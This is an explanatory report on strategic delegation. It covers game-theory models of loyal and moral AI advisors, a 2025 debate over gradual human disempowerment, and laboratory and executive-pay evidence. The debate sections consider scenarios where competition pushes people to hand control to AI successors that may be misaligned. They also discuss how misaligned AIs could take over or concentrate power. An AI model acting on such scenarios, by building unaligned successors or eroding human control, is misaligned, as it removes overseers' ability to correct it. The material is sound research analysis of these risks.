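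An unreliable restriction has the opposite effect. If moral AI leaves its user free to defect 20 percent of the time, others still cooperate with her, which makes moral AI more attractive. People therefore keep using it until the share of conditional cooperators has fallen to one seventh. Ao and Wu proved this only for small failure rates, which in this example means below one third.

The third change lets people refuse to play after seeing the other side's AI. Everyone, including selfish people, can then end up using moral AI and refusing to play with anyone who doesn't. In that case everyone earns 3, and conditional cooperators are no longer at a disadvantage. A matching program could offer similar protection, since it would defect against an unconstrained AI rather than let it exploit the user, but Ao and Wu's users do not have that option.

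The right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome. Suppose refusing leaves both sides with 0.5, less than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. If a tenth of the population are conditional cooperators, they may all use moral AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people keep the unconstrained AI. Conditional cooperators then mostly meet people they refuse, so they earn 0.75 on average, while selfish people earn 0.95. Without the right to refuse, nobody would have used moral AI with so few conditional cooperators in the population, and everyone would have earned 1.

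The model is not based on data, and Ao and Wu chose its payoffs for illustration. It also assumes that human preferences become more common when they earn people more, which would probably take far longer than replacing one generation of AI agents with the next. Exploitation is a danger even without that assumption, because a person whose agent always cooperates can lose to a selfish stranger the first time they meet. Her advisor should therefore want to know whether she can refuse to deal with the stranger.

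## The argument over whether a loyal AI advisor would recommend giving up control

In 2025, AI researchers argued over whether people with loyal AI advisors would end up giving control to AI systems.

The dispute began when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warned in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. They expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thinking, and votes and consumer choices to count for less. Decision-makers who try to keep people involved would lose out to those who don't.

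In the discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that people could simply ask their AIs where things were heading. David Duvenaud, a co-author, called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed.

### Asking the AI first

Greenblatt assumed that developers could cheaply build AIs that each do what one person wants, which he called single-single alignment. People would then ask these AIs what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government. If the AIs predicted that an arrangement would leave humans with no power, people would choose another.

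He didn't think this required anyone to be public-spirited. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, and he expected them to be too savvy to put in charge an AI that served some abstract mission instead of them. He granted that problems people can solve only by coordinating might be different.

A critic in the discussion thought asking for advice would be too slow, because if an AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to decide will fall behind. Greenblatt answered that he had not meant advice as a substitute for delegation, and that the owner of a loyal and very capable AI does even better by letting it make all the decisions. His concern was who ultimately gets to spend the profits.

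The two agreed that people would delegate a great deal, but disagreed about whether people could keep final authority. An owner who can still redirect her AI and its earnings whenever she likes has delegated her decisions without giving up control.

### An honest offer

The critic's best example involves no deception. An AI that does what its user wants tells her that it can build a successor. The AI thinks the successor has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that it would also try to do what she wants, but if it is aligned, she will win. The AI asks whether she wants the successor, and she says yes.

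Whether a loyal advisor should recommend the successor depends on what the principal can expect without it. Suppose two rival principals get the same offer. Winning is worth 100 to each, and losing to the other is worth 20. If neither accepts, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accepts, she wins as long as her successor is aligned. If both accept, their chances are even again, but a misaligned successor on either side leaves both with nothing. The table shows their expected payoffs, with principal 1 first.

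| | Principal 2 refuses | Principal 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 refuses | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| Principal 1 accepts | 90, 18 | 48.6, 48.6 |

Each principal does better by accepting the successor, whatever the other does, so both advisors recommend it. As with the managers' bonuses, both principals end up worse off, with 48.6 instead of 60.

These numbers make losing to the rival nearly as bad as ruin. If losing were worth 90, each principal would do better to refuse regardless of what the other did, because a slightly better outcome wouldn't justify a 10 percent risk of ruin. An advisor that overestimates how bad a rival's victory would be will recommend gambles that its principal should refuse.

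A principal may also want to make her own decisions, regardless of the outcome. Suppose she can no longer do so if she accepts the successor. In the table, accepting gains her about 30 in either case, so a loyal advisor should tell her to refuse if making her own decisions is worth more than 31 to her.

The critic doubted that such people would stay in power for long, because leaders who refuse to hand decisions to AI would struggle to keep their positions against those who feel powerful even as they hand over more and more. If so, competition would gradually replace principals who value control with ones who don't, even if every advisor gave good advice.

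### Two teams

The critic then proposed a simple model in which two teams of people and AIs, A and B, compete. People are in charge of both teams at the start and decide whether to stay in charge for the next week. At the end of the week, only the more powerful team survives. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The people in B ask their AI to make B as powerful as possible while ensuring that they stay in charge. The critic predicted that A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in charge.

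B's condition can only rule options out, so B can at best tie with A if the teams are otherwise equal. The model doesn't specify how much power B loses because of the condition, but the weaker team disappears, so even a tiny shortfall would eliminate B.

Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether B would lose some power once or keep losing it. He also suggested a different instruction for B's AI, which was to make B's people as powerful as possible in expectation. With that goal, B's people might accept the successor with a 90 percent chance of being aligned, which they would have to reject if they insisted on being sure to stay in charge.

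In his version, A and B are AI companies. A's only goal is for AI systems descended from its own to have power, while B wants its people to control as many resources as possible. B's head start is random, with every value from three months behind to three months ahead equally likely.

If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete exactly as A's does and let B's people decide later what to do with the resources. Keeping those people alive in the meantime would take very few resources once AIs are powerful. B would therefore win almost half the time, even if the winner takes everything.

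If alignment isn't solved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposed that B delays by a month to work on safety, and that this gives it a 50 percent chance of ending up with AIs that try to keep people in power. After the delay, B is still ahead only if its head start was more than a month, which is true for two of the six months in the range. The chance that B wins with its people in charge is therefore

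$$\frac{2}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

compared with about one half if alignment were already solved.

B's advisor can't offer B's people that one-half chance of staying in charge, though. If B doesn't delay, it wins half of the races, but its people stay in charge only if its rushed AI is aligned. If the AI is aligned with probability $p$, they stay in charge with probability $p/2$. The month of safety work is therefore worthwhile only if $p$ is below one third.

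If B's AI offers the successor with a 90 percent chance of being aligned and B uses it at once, B's people end up in charge 45 percent of the time. Even if a month's delay removed the risk of misalignment, they would end up in charge only 33 percent of the time, because A would win the other races. A loyal advisor would therefore tell B's people to take the risk, even though they want only to stay in charge. The critic's worry thus holds in Greenblatt's own model when the race is close and the loser gets nothing.

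Coordination would help if A's people also wanted to keep control. If both companies then delayed by a month, B would again win half of the races, and its chance of winning with its people in charge would rise from one sixth to one quarter. Greenblatt thought the companies could in principle coordinate if A's people cared about control, but that this might not work. He also denied that his example showed gradual disempowerment, because the problem was that B failed to align its AIs and nobody at A cared about staying in control.

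### A one-time cost or a lasting one

Greenblatt thought that he and the critic disagreed mainly about whether safety requires a one-time sacrifice or a lasting one. He expected that after some initial work, loyal AIs would help keep their successors loyal. The critic expected trade-offs between safety and performance to continue even after researchers had solved alignment, because checking that each new system deserved trust would still take substantial resources.

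The difference between a one-time loss and a continuing one is small at first. Suppose two companies start out equal and B gives up 20 percent of its resources to make its AI safe. If the two then grow at the same rate, B has 44 percent of their combined resources from then on. Suppose instead that safety makes B fall 2 percent further behind A every month. B also has about 44 percent after a year, but it has 23 percent after five years and 8 percent after ten.

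Nobody in the exchange had data on which kind of cost to expect, and the answer may depend on what keeping control involves. Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on labour. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the rest, and the other employs ten AI workers. Investors would prefer the company without the person. The cost in this example is lasting, but it comes from employing people rather than from keeping control. An owner who sets her company's aims and decides how to spend its profits might cost it almost nothing, but if she has to approve every decision, the delay costs the company something every day.

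Zvi Mowshowitz sided with the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025). He expects those who cede more control to AIs to win at every level, at the expense of those who cede less. He also thinks stopping people from using AI systems would take far more coordination than stopping developers from building them.

A reader of his review replied that a corrigible AI would solve the problem. "Corrigible" usually describes an AI that lets people correct it, but the reader meant something stronger, an AI that works as an extension of its user. The reader compared it to walking on prosthetic legs rather than being carried in a sedan chair. If such an AI were as capable as any other, its owner would get the whole direct gain without handing over control. The reader admitted that the idea was still far from a technical plan.

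### Where aggression comes in

A beats B because its AI works without a restriction. This gain is direct, since A would win by the same margin even if B never learned how A was run. The thought experiment may be a reason to hand over control, but it gives A's people no reason to choose an AI whose aims differ from their own.

They would have a strategic reason only if B slowed down when it saw such an AI. In a close race, B might instead skip its month of safety work to keep up. B could then lose control of its AI, which might also be bad for A's people.

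Duvenaud raised a case in which commitment does matter. He imagined local governments in an arms race, each with its own highly capable AI diplomat, and asked whether the diplomats could stop the race. He worried that the more sophisticated ones might rush to commit first, and that the less sophisticated might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because they feared losing out in the end.

Suppose two governments are bargaining over gains worth 100. Two ordinary diplomats split them equally. A hard-line diplomat irrevocably refuses anything below 70, so an ordinary diplomat facing one settles for 30. Two hard-liners never reach a deal, so both sides get nothing. If the governments choose at the same time and the chance that the other side sends a hard-liner is $q$, a government expects $70(1-q)$ from sending a hard-liner and $50(1-q) + 30q$ from sending an ordinary diplomat. A loyal advisor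 should therefore recommend the hard-liner only if $q$ is below 40 percent.

In this case, the recommendation depends on whether the advisor expects the other side to get the same advice. If both advisors recommend a hard-liner, both governments get nothing, and each would have done better with an ordinary diplomat. The only equilibrium that treats both sides alike is for each to send a hard-liner 40 percent of the time. Talks then fail 16 percent of the time, and each side expects 42 instead of 50. With the 90 percent successor, the recommendation is the same whatever advice the advisor expects the rival to get.

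The example of the diplomats also shows a weakness in Greenblatt's case. He relied partly on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with loyal AIs can copy any strategy a competitor would use, so they keep roughly the share of wealth and influence they started with, at least if they save it. This is plausible for direct gains. If A's AI designs a better factory, B's can design one too. But if a government appoints a hard-liner after its rival has already committed to one, it gets nothing instead of the 30 it could have had.

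Duvenaud was not certain that loyal AIs would fail to solve such problems. He wrote that it depends on whether collective action becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. People might be fine if avoiding a race required only small sacrifices, but they might knowingly enter one if avoiding it required large sacrifices. Greenblatt found it at least somewhat plausible that poor coordination would lead to a race to hand power to AIs, and that misaligned AIs would then take over or a few people would seize power. He thought these dangers were different from the ones in the paper.

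### When the principal is an organisation

One of the paper's co-authors replied to Greenblatt that companies and states, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems, and that these institutions serve people much less well than they seem to. The co-author argued that if AIs are loyal to these institutions, people could lose power even if every AI does its job.

Greenblatt accepted that aligning every AI with something like a charity's mission would cause problems. But he expected people to control organisations explicitly, with AI representatives looking after their interests. A company exists to benefit its shareholders, and they would not benefit from being dead or powerless. Even if institutions misled many people, he thought some people would keep their power, and that courts could deal with organisations that went astray.

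The reply was that this overstates how much individuals control even now. Chief executives and prime ministers get money and status from their institutions, and in return they largely do what the institution needs to survive and grow.

Whether an advisor is loyal to the owner or to the firm's profit can reverse its recommendation. In the market where a more aggressive manager adds at most 48 to profit, an owner who values her control at 60 should keep it. An advisor loyal to the firm's profit would ignore her loss of control and recommend the handover. Even if everything it told her were true, she would still need a second advisor loyal to her own interests.

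A user might have trouble finding a loyal AI advisor. One participant in the discussion doubted that any developer was seriously trying to align AIs with individual users. The same participant imagined an AI that would be truthful but not loyal. It would politely tell its user that the government needs massive reform, explain that it can't help with that because overseers aligned with the government are watching, and offer some mental health advice instead.

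*The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes requiring developers to give outside companies deep enough access to adapt their models, so that customers could choose who aligned their AI. This might help because an owner could then use a leading model without relying on its developer to make it loyal to her.

Leaders may not ask even a loyal advisor the right question. Another participant pointed out that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have advised against them. US officials who restricted COVID testing early in the pandemic would probably have asked an AI what the standard procedure was, or how to avoid embarrassment, rather than whether testing should be illegal.

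People who ignore good advice might just lose influence to people who follow it. On that view, even if only one person in a hundred listened, humans would lose much of their influence once and then keep the rest. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a treaty, because if half the decision-makers let their AIs negotiate an end to a race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

### A representative for everyone

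Greenblatt proposed giving people AI representatives to address many of these problems. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argued that this would help, but not enough. He asked readers to imagine that people hold 60 percent of the world's influence, companies 20 percent and states 20 percent, and that every person then gets a loyal AI. Companies and states would presumably get AIs too, and could afford to run more powerful ones.

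People who sue a large company already face better lawyers. But companies still rely on human thinking, so one person can sometimes outsmart them. Kulveit expects this to change when a company can spend far more than its opponent on computing power. Even if every AI were equally capable, a company could design its AIs to share information and work together, while the AIs representing millions of people would have different goals and might struggle to cooperate. He concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

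He admitted that nobody had a good theory of how differences in intelligence affect the bargains AIs reach. His research group had tried to study this by letting AIs negotiate with each other, but had cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money.

One reader wanted the government to give each citizen an equally powerful AI and let these AIs debate under fixed rules, as in a giant parliament. Without such a system, the reader thought, people who started out rich and gave their AIs the most freedom would pull ahead. Another thought Kulveit had underestimated the representatives, since AIs with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. A third doubted that equal advisors would be enough, because rich people could use strategies that require a lot of capital.

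Duvenaud compared people with AI representatives to monkeys whose forest lies next to a growing city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them. But these representatives can't always take part in the economy as effectively as people who work for themselves, so they become a small, poor constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then rent ruins them. Their representatives can see this coming and never give disloyal advice.

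The analogy assumes that representing someone is a lasting handicap, which Greenblatt disputed. It also doesn't explain who ends up owning the city. One reader of Kulveit's post asked why companies would do things that were catastrophic for their own shareholders, and a later essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a similar point. The essay says the most convincing versions of the argument rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in the hands of a few people. If a few people do end up with most of the power, their loyal advisors will have served them well, but everyone else could have lost even with equally loyal advisors.

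## Laboratory experiments with human owners and managers

A loyal advisor who recommends an aggressive agent relies on a forecast of how the rival's agent will respond. Economists have tested such forecasts by paying students to act as the owners and managers of competing firms.

Huck and colleagues ran an experiment on their simplified market with 72 students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each owner offered her manager either a bonus of 12 per unit or no bonus. Both owners and both managers then saw the two contracts, and each manager chose to make 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. Each owner kept the same manager for 15 "years" and could change his contract every year.

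The owners had no other reason to prefer either contract. A manager's pay did not come out of his owner's profit, and a fixed deduction from the bonus contract kept average pay the same under both contracts.

In theory, every owner should offer the bonus, and a manager without one should produce less when facing a manager who has it. Huck and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment. The theory failed in the first two, so they added a third, in which managers chose output only once a year, to give it the best chance of holding.

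| | Theory | Same rival throughout, four decisions a year | New rival each year, four decisions a year | New rival each year, one decision a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' choices that included the bonus | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| Output with the bonus, against a manager without it | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| Output without the bonus, against a manager with it | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |

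Owners also became less willing over time to offer the bonus when managers made four decisions a year. When they also faced a new rival each year, no owner offered it in the last five years.

### Why the bonus did not pay

Managers without a bonus produced more against a manager with a bonus than against one without when they dealt with the same rival for at least four decisions. With a fixed rival, for example, their average output was about 19 units against a manager without a bonus and 23 against one with a bonus. When they met a rival for only one decision, they produced about half a unit less against a manager with a bonus.

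Refusing to cut output costs such a manager little and hurts his rival a lot. Suppose the rival manager has the bonus and makes 28 units. If the manager without the bonus makes 16, his firm earns 256 and the rival firm earns 448. If he makes 20, his firm earns 240 and the rival firm earns 336. His firm loses 16 and the rival firm loses 112, which leaves the rival's owner with less than the 400 she could have expected without the bonus.

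Owners therefore earned less by offering the bonus, although the theory advised them to offer it. With one decision a year, the average outputs imply that an owner earned about 345 if she alone offered the bonus and about 376 if neither owner did. If her rival offered it, she earned about 236 if she offered it too and about 270 if she did not. Huck and colleagues found that owners did better without the bonus in all three treatments, whatever the rival offered. There is little evidence on markets where both owners offered it, because this happened in only 13 of 270 market-years.

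Huck and colleagues considered whether the owners were cooperating, as people often do in a prisoner's dilemma. They thought this might explain why owners offered few bonuses at first, but not why they offered even fewer later. In an earlier experiment they cite, people cooperated 22 percent of the time with changing partners, and cooperation declined with experience. In their own experiment, owners left out the bonus at least two-thirds of the time in every phase of every treatment.

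Huck and colleagues preferred the explanation that people dislike earning less than someone else and will pay to reduce the gap. They suggested that strategic delegation might work better between firms with different costs, where some inequality is unavoidable and backing down might make earnings more equal. But they did not measure how participants felt about inequality. The managers who met the same rival several times may also have held out in the hope that the rival would give in.

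### Testing both halves of the theory

Potters and Yang tested their model, in which the best choice is an aggressive agent when actions are strategic substitutes and a gentle one when they are strategic complements. They recruited 180 participants at Tilburg University and held five sessions for each case. The instructions used the terms "weights" and "inputs" instead of referring to managers and markets.

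Each principal chose a weight between 0 and 2 and kept it for three rounds, facing a randomly drawn rival in each. As in the model, a weight below 1 made her agent gentle and a weight above 1 made him aggressive.

| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted weight | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average weight chosen | 1.382 | 1.186 |
| Most common weight | 2 | 1 |
| Share of weights above 1 | 74% | about 60% |
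| Principals' average payoff | 64.5 | 44.6 |
| Predicted payoff with the best weights | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Predicted payoff if both weights are 1 | 73.5 | 44.4 |

The principals chose more aggressive agents with substitutes than with complements, as the theory predicts. The average weight was almost exactly the predicted value with substitutes, but with complements it was above 1 in all five sessions and showed no sign of falling towards the predicted 0.6.

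Potters and Yang traced the second result to the agents. Given the weights the principals had chosen, the agents should have set an average input of 6.57, but they set 7.33. In this treatment, a higher input helps the other side, so the agents were more cooperative than their incentives justified. Earlier experiments had found the same tendency when people set prices for themselves.

A principal whose agent is already gentle has less reason to make him gentler. Potters and Yang estimated how the agents had responded to the weights and calculated that the best weight for both principals would have been 1.10 instead of 0.6. The same estimates imply a best weight of about 1.42 if the principals had ignored the rival's response, because they would have needed an aggressive contract just to offset their agents' generosity. So the strategic reason for choosing a gentler agent remained, but the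 agents' own behaviour outweighed it.

On these estimates, a principal facing an average rival would have earned only about 1.5 points less with the theory's recommended weight of 0.6 than with 1.10. If both principals had chosen 0.6, each would have earned more than they actually did.

### A correct prediction with little gain

The close match with strategic substitutes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because although the principals chose aggressive agents, the rivals' agents barely reacted to them.

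*Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation* (Yang, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, reports a much smaller response than the theory predicts. When one principal raised her weight by 1, the rival's agent reduced his input by only 0.107 on average, while Yang calculated an average predicted reduction of 1.781. That average overstates the gap, because the predicted response is very steep at low weights. But even when both weights are between 1 and 2, the theory predicts a reduction of at least 0.125, and about 0.36 at the equilibrium weight of 1.4.

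Because rivals retreated so little, an aggressive agent had little strategic value. Potters and Yang's estimates imply these payoffs for a principal whose rival has chosen the average weight.

| Principal's own weight | Approximate payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5 |
| 1.382, the average choice | 68.1 |
| 2, the most common choice | 64.3 |

These figures leave out much of the variation in the agents' choices, and that variation reduced the principals' actual payoffs. But the figures suggest that an advisor would have had almost no reason to recommend the average contract over an agent who shared the principal's aims, and good reason to advise against the most common contract.

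They also suggest why these principals did not give up aggressive contracts as Huck and colleagues' owners did. In the Berlin experiment with a fixed rival, an owner earned an average of 293 when only she offered the bonus, but more than 400 when neither owner did. The loss was easy to notice, and owners had 15 years to learn from it. In Tilburg, each principal made only seven choices that counted, and she lost less than one point by having a moderately aggressive agent. Agents there with the less aggressive contract also punished their more aggressive counterparts, but Potters and Yang found that they did not punish them enough to make aggressive contracts clearly unprofitable.

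Potters and Yang report the same pattern in the version of the experiment they published in 2025. Owners gave managers aggressive incentives under substitutes but did not give them gentle ones under complements.

### Owners who could choose only aggressive contracts

The strongest apparent support for the theory comes from an experiment in Spain. In *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues, 2016), 144 students ran firms for 50 periods. Each owner could reward her manager for a mixture of the firm's own profit and either its revenue or the difference between its profit and the rival's. She also chose how much weight to put on the firm's own profit, from 0 to 1.

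Owners rewarded profit alone in only 4 to 6 percent of contracts. They chose to reward relative profit 72 percent of the time, and the share rose from below 40 percent in the first period to almost 90 percent in the last. The theory predicts that owners will not reward profit alone and that they will prefer relative profit to revenue.

But the scale made one of these results, the choice of aggressive contracts, likely. Pure profit was at one end and every other choice made the manager more aggressive, so an owner who picked a weight without much thought would probably have ended up with an aggressive contract. The average weights were in fact close to the middle of the scale, at about 0.6 for contracts based on revenue and 0.5 for those based on relative profit. The theory predicted 0.2 and 0.67 when both owners used the same kind of contract. The owners also chose much the same weights whichever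 kind of contract their rival offered.

The managers responded only weakly to these contracts. When both firms rewarded relative profit, moving a manager's weight from 0 to 1 reduced his output by about 28 units, while the theory predicts a reduction of about 170 against a rival with an average contract. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no significant response to the rival manager's weight, so there is again little sign that aggressive contracts made rivals produce less.

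The managers all produced more than the theory predicted. When both managers had relative-profit contracts, they made about 359 units each, compared with a predicted 300. Profits were 59 percent below what the theory predicted for the contracts the owners had chosen. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues suggest that noisy feedback may have made it hard for managers to learn, and that managers may have blamed their contracts for low earnings caused by their own decisions.

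Practice may bring owners' results closer to the theory. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues describe an experiment by Du, Heywood and Ye in which one owner wanted profit and the other wanted to maximise social welfare. The results partly matched the theory, but only when owners had first gained experience in training sessions with robot managers.

### Delegates in bargaining

An agent can also help a principal without making the rival fear the agent's aims. In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, found that proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether delegation was required or optional.

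Huck and colleagues suggest this may be because the responder is less willing to punish an unfair offer if refusing it also hurts the delegate. The delegate did not commit the proposer to anything that would explain the result.

Responders may also blame the proposer less when a delegate makes the offer. Yang reviews experiments in which people escaped some of the punishment for an unfair decision by letting someone else make it. In her own experiment, a principal or her delegate chose between a fair division among four people and one that favoured the principal and delegate. Delegation reduced the punishment for the unfair choice but also reduced the reward for the fair one. A principal who expects to act generously may therefore do better to make the decision herself.

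Delegation worked less well for responders. Fershtman and Gneezy found that a responder got a smaller share when she used unobserved delegation, because proposers expected her delegate to be more willing to accept a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok had argued that a proposer who sees an agent but not his contract should expect the agent to be less willing to accept such an offer, since a responder would hardly pay someone to give in. The proposers in the experiment do not seem to have reasoned that way, so an advisor who counted on that reasoning could leave her principal worse off than if the principal had bargained in person.

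People also misrepresent who is making the decision when nobody can check. In the experiment reported in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), a proposer could tell the responder that a third party had chosen the division. A significant number of proposers chose it themselves and claimed to have delegated. A loyal advisor who tells her principal the truth might still recommend that the principal tell others such a lie, unless the principal minds lying or the lie is likely to be discovered.

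### Delegates who make investment safe

Yang also tested a use of commitment that benefits both sides. Suppose one person can pay for an investment that increases the sum she and a partner will share. Once she has paid, her partner can offer her less than she spent, and she may accept because refusing would leave her with even less. If she expects this, she doesn't invest, which economists call the hold-up problem.

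The investor can protect herself by appointing a delegate with an incentive to refuse any offer that doesn't cover her costs. Her partner can instead appoint a delegate with an incentive not to make such an offer. In theory, either contract solves the problem.

In the experiment, participants wrote the predicted contracts in only about 40 percent of interactions. When they did, investment was significantly higher and hold-up was less frequent. Participants chose their own contracts, so part of the difference may come from the kind of people who wrote the protective ones. Still, many principals passed up a form of delegation that could have helped them, so they might have benefited from a good advisor.

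### How an advisor could use these results

An advisor who knew only the theory would tell the owners in Huck and colleagues' experiment to offer the bonus, but if she also knew the results, she would advise against it unless she had good evidence about the rival manager.

Suppose the aggressive manager will make 28 units and the rival will either cut back to 16 or stay at 20. The owner earns 448 in the first case, 336 in the second and 400 if neither firm uses a bonus. If the rival backs down with probability $p$, the bonus pays only if

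$$448p + 336(1-p) > 400$$

which means that $p$ must be above 4/7, or about 57 percent. The advisor therefore needs more than a reason to think that the rival would benefit from backing down. She needs to think it more likely than not that he will actually do so.

Experience with student managers may be a poor guide to that probability in real firms. The stakes were small, and participants in the Dutch and Spanish experiments earned about 19 euros on average. Executives may also behave differently from students. Yang describes a study by Fehr and List in which students and the chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills played the same trust game, where one person sends money to another and hopes to get some of it back. The executives were more trusting and more trustworthy. The game involved no rival firms, so it doesn't show whether executives would be quicker than students to back down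 or to retaliate.

The designs are better suited to testing how people respond to a known contract. Experimenters can choose whether actions are substitutes or complements and make sure that everyone sees the agents' incentives, which is rarely possible in real firms. But the market experiments leave out the main drawback of delegating. Owners lost nothing by letting someone else decide, and they could change the contract after a few rounds at most. An owner who would mind losing control permanently would need a larger expected gain to delegate than these participants did.

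The experiments also provide little evidence about races for a single prize. Shogren and Baik's experiment suggests that commitment can work in contests, but its contestants committed to a level of effort themselves rather than delegating to an agent with different aims.

Experiments with human managers don't show whether AI agents would back down. If the managers in Berlin held out because they hated to fall behind, an AI agent that cared only about its owner's profit might back down, and the aggressive contract would then pay off. But an AI agent might also have learned to retaliate, or its owner might have told it to match any increase in output. An advisor would have to find out how the rival's agent responds to aggression before recommending an aggressive agent.

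## Evidence from executive pay

Companies deciding how to pay a chief executive have far more at stake than students in a laboratory. Many reward sales as well as profit, as firms that compete on quantity should do according to the theory. But a board can have other reasons for rewarding sales, so the contracts alone do not show that it wants to influence rivals.

Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, tried to isolate the strategic reason by studying a change in what rivals could see about executive pay.

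### A rule that opened contracts to rivals

Public companies in the United States have long had to report how much they pay their top executives. In 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, also required them to explain how they set that pay, including which targets an executive had to meet. Companies whose financial year ended after 15 December had to comply for 2006, and the rest for 2007.

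Katz argued that a secret contract cannot make a rival back down. If so, the disclosure rule made revenue-based pay more useful as a strategic tool, but it should not have changed the ordinary reasons for such pay, such as protecting an executive from unpredictable costs. Owners who use pay strategically should therefore have added revenue targets when they had to start publishing such targets. The regulator wanted to inform investors, and Bloomfield thought it implausible that competition between the companies had prompted the rule.

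Companies could have published their pay formulas earlier, but few did, and rivals had reason to doubt those that did. Bloomfield cites a study which found that companies routinely departed from their announced pay plans between 1993 and 2003. A pay consultant told him that such departures became rarer after 2006 because boards had to justify them in public.

### Sorting the companies

Bloomfield's sample covers 866 companies from 2002 to 2009, with 4,156 annual observations. For each year, he recorded whether any of the chief executive's pay depended on a revenue target. He expected the rule to matter most for companies with large market shares in industries where actions are strategic substitutes. He called these companies Cournot, or quantity, competitors, whether or not they actually set quantities. He used the term "price competition" for industries with strategic complements.

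He sorted 48 industries in three ways. His main method, adapted from one Kedia published in 2006, uses quarterly accounts to estimate how much profit a company gains from extra sales, and whether that gain shrinks or grows when its rivals sell more. If it shrinks, he classed the industry as a quantity competitor. The second method identifies industries with a lot of property and equipment, where companies cannot quickly change how much they produce. The third identifies industries with low spending on advertising or research, a sign that companies sell similar products.

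The three methods agree on only 21 of the 48 industries. All three classify coal as a quantity competitor and tobacco as a price competitor, but steel is a price competitor on the main method and a quantity competitor on the other two. Random sorting errors would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so Bloomfield's similar results with each method are some evidence for his conclusion, although the errors may not be random.

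### What the large companies did

About 10 percent of quantity competitors added revenue-based pay for the first time in their first year under the rule. The figure was above 15 percent for companies with above-median market shares and below 7 percent for the others. The net change seems to have been smaller. Among large quantity competitors with data for every year, the share with revenue-based pay rose from about 15 percent before the rule to 21 percent in 2006. Like most owners in the Berlin experiment, most of these companies still did not use it.

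Because the rule had two starting dates, Bloomfield could check whether it caused the change. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more common each kind of target became in 2006 among companies that had to comply that year, compared with those that had another year to comply. It covers only companies with above-median market shares.

| Target and type of company | Kedia's method | Property and equipment | Advertising and research |
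|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, quantity competitors | 13.2 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Revenue, price competitors | 2.3 | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| Earnings, quantity competitors | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Cash flow, quantity competitors | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 |

Only the figures in the first row are statistically distinguishable from zero. When the remaining large firms that compete on quantity had to comply a year later, their use of revenue targets also rose, by about 12 points.

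The table's estimates for price competitors have margins of error of more than 10 points, so an equally large rise among them is possible. Bloomfield's direct comparison of the two groups is more convincing. On his main method, doubling market share made a quantity competitor about 2.5 points more likely to have revenue-based pay after the rule, relative to before, and a price competitor about 1.2 points less likely. The gap between the groups is statistically significant on all three methods. The decrease for price competitors is only weakly significant, but it fits the theory that they gain from gentler managers.

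*Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), the published version of the study, again found that quantity competitors with large market shares added revenue-based pay. The change coincided with more spending on production and lower profit margins, as the theory predicts when several owners reward sales at once.

### Other reasons to reward sales

Revenue-based pay was more common among price competitors. Bloomfield's summary statistics imply that about 40 percent of them used it in an average year, compared with about 24 percent of quantity competitors. If strategy were the main reason firms reward sales, quantity competitors should have used it more often.

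Boards evidently have other motives. *Alignment between Compensation-Contracting and Value-Relevance Roles of Revenues* (Liu, Srivastava and Yin, 2023) found that companies use revenue targets when investors can learn something about a company's value from revenue that they cannot learn from earnings. For example, a young company may be losing money while it wins customers who will be profitable later. In *Compensation Disclosures and Strategic Commitment* (2021), a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Bloomfield himself credited the ordinary theory of pay, in which owners reward signs of productive work, with a "remarkable ability" to explain real contracts.

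These motives can explain the rise after 2006 only if they changed at the same time, and mainly for large companies that compete on quantity. Bloomfield compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies cannot account for his results. He also reasoned that a new problem in motivating executives would probably have changed other targets or the share of pay at risk, but he found no clear change in either. The results also held when he left out each industry in turn.

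Better reporting is harder to rule out as an explanation. Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017) describe a dramatic increase in the disclosure of performance targets after 2006, so some companies may already have been rewarding sales without disclosing it. Bloomfield left out the roughly 8 percent of observations with descriptions too vague to classify, but this would not exclude a company that had failed to mention a revenue target. Some companies had also probably settled their 2006 bonus plans before the regulator passed the rule that year. However, better reporting should also have revealed more earnings and cash-flow targets, and Bloomfield found no clear increase in those.

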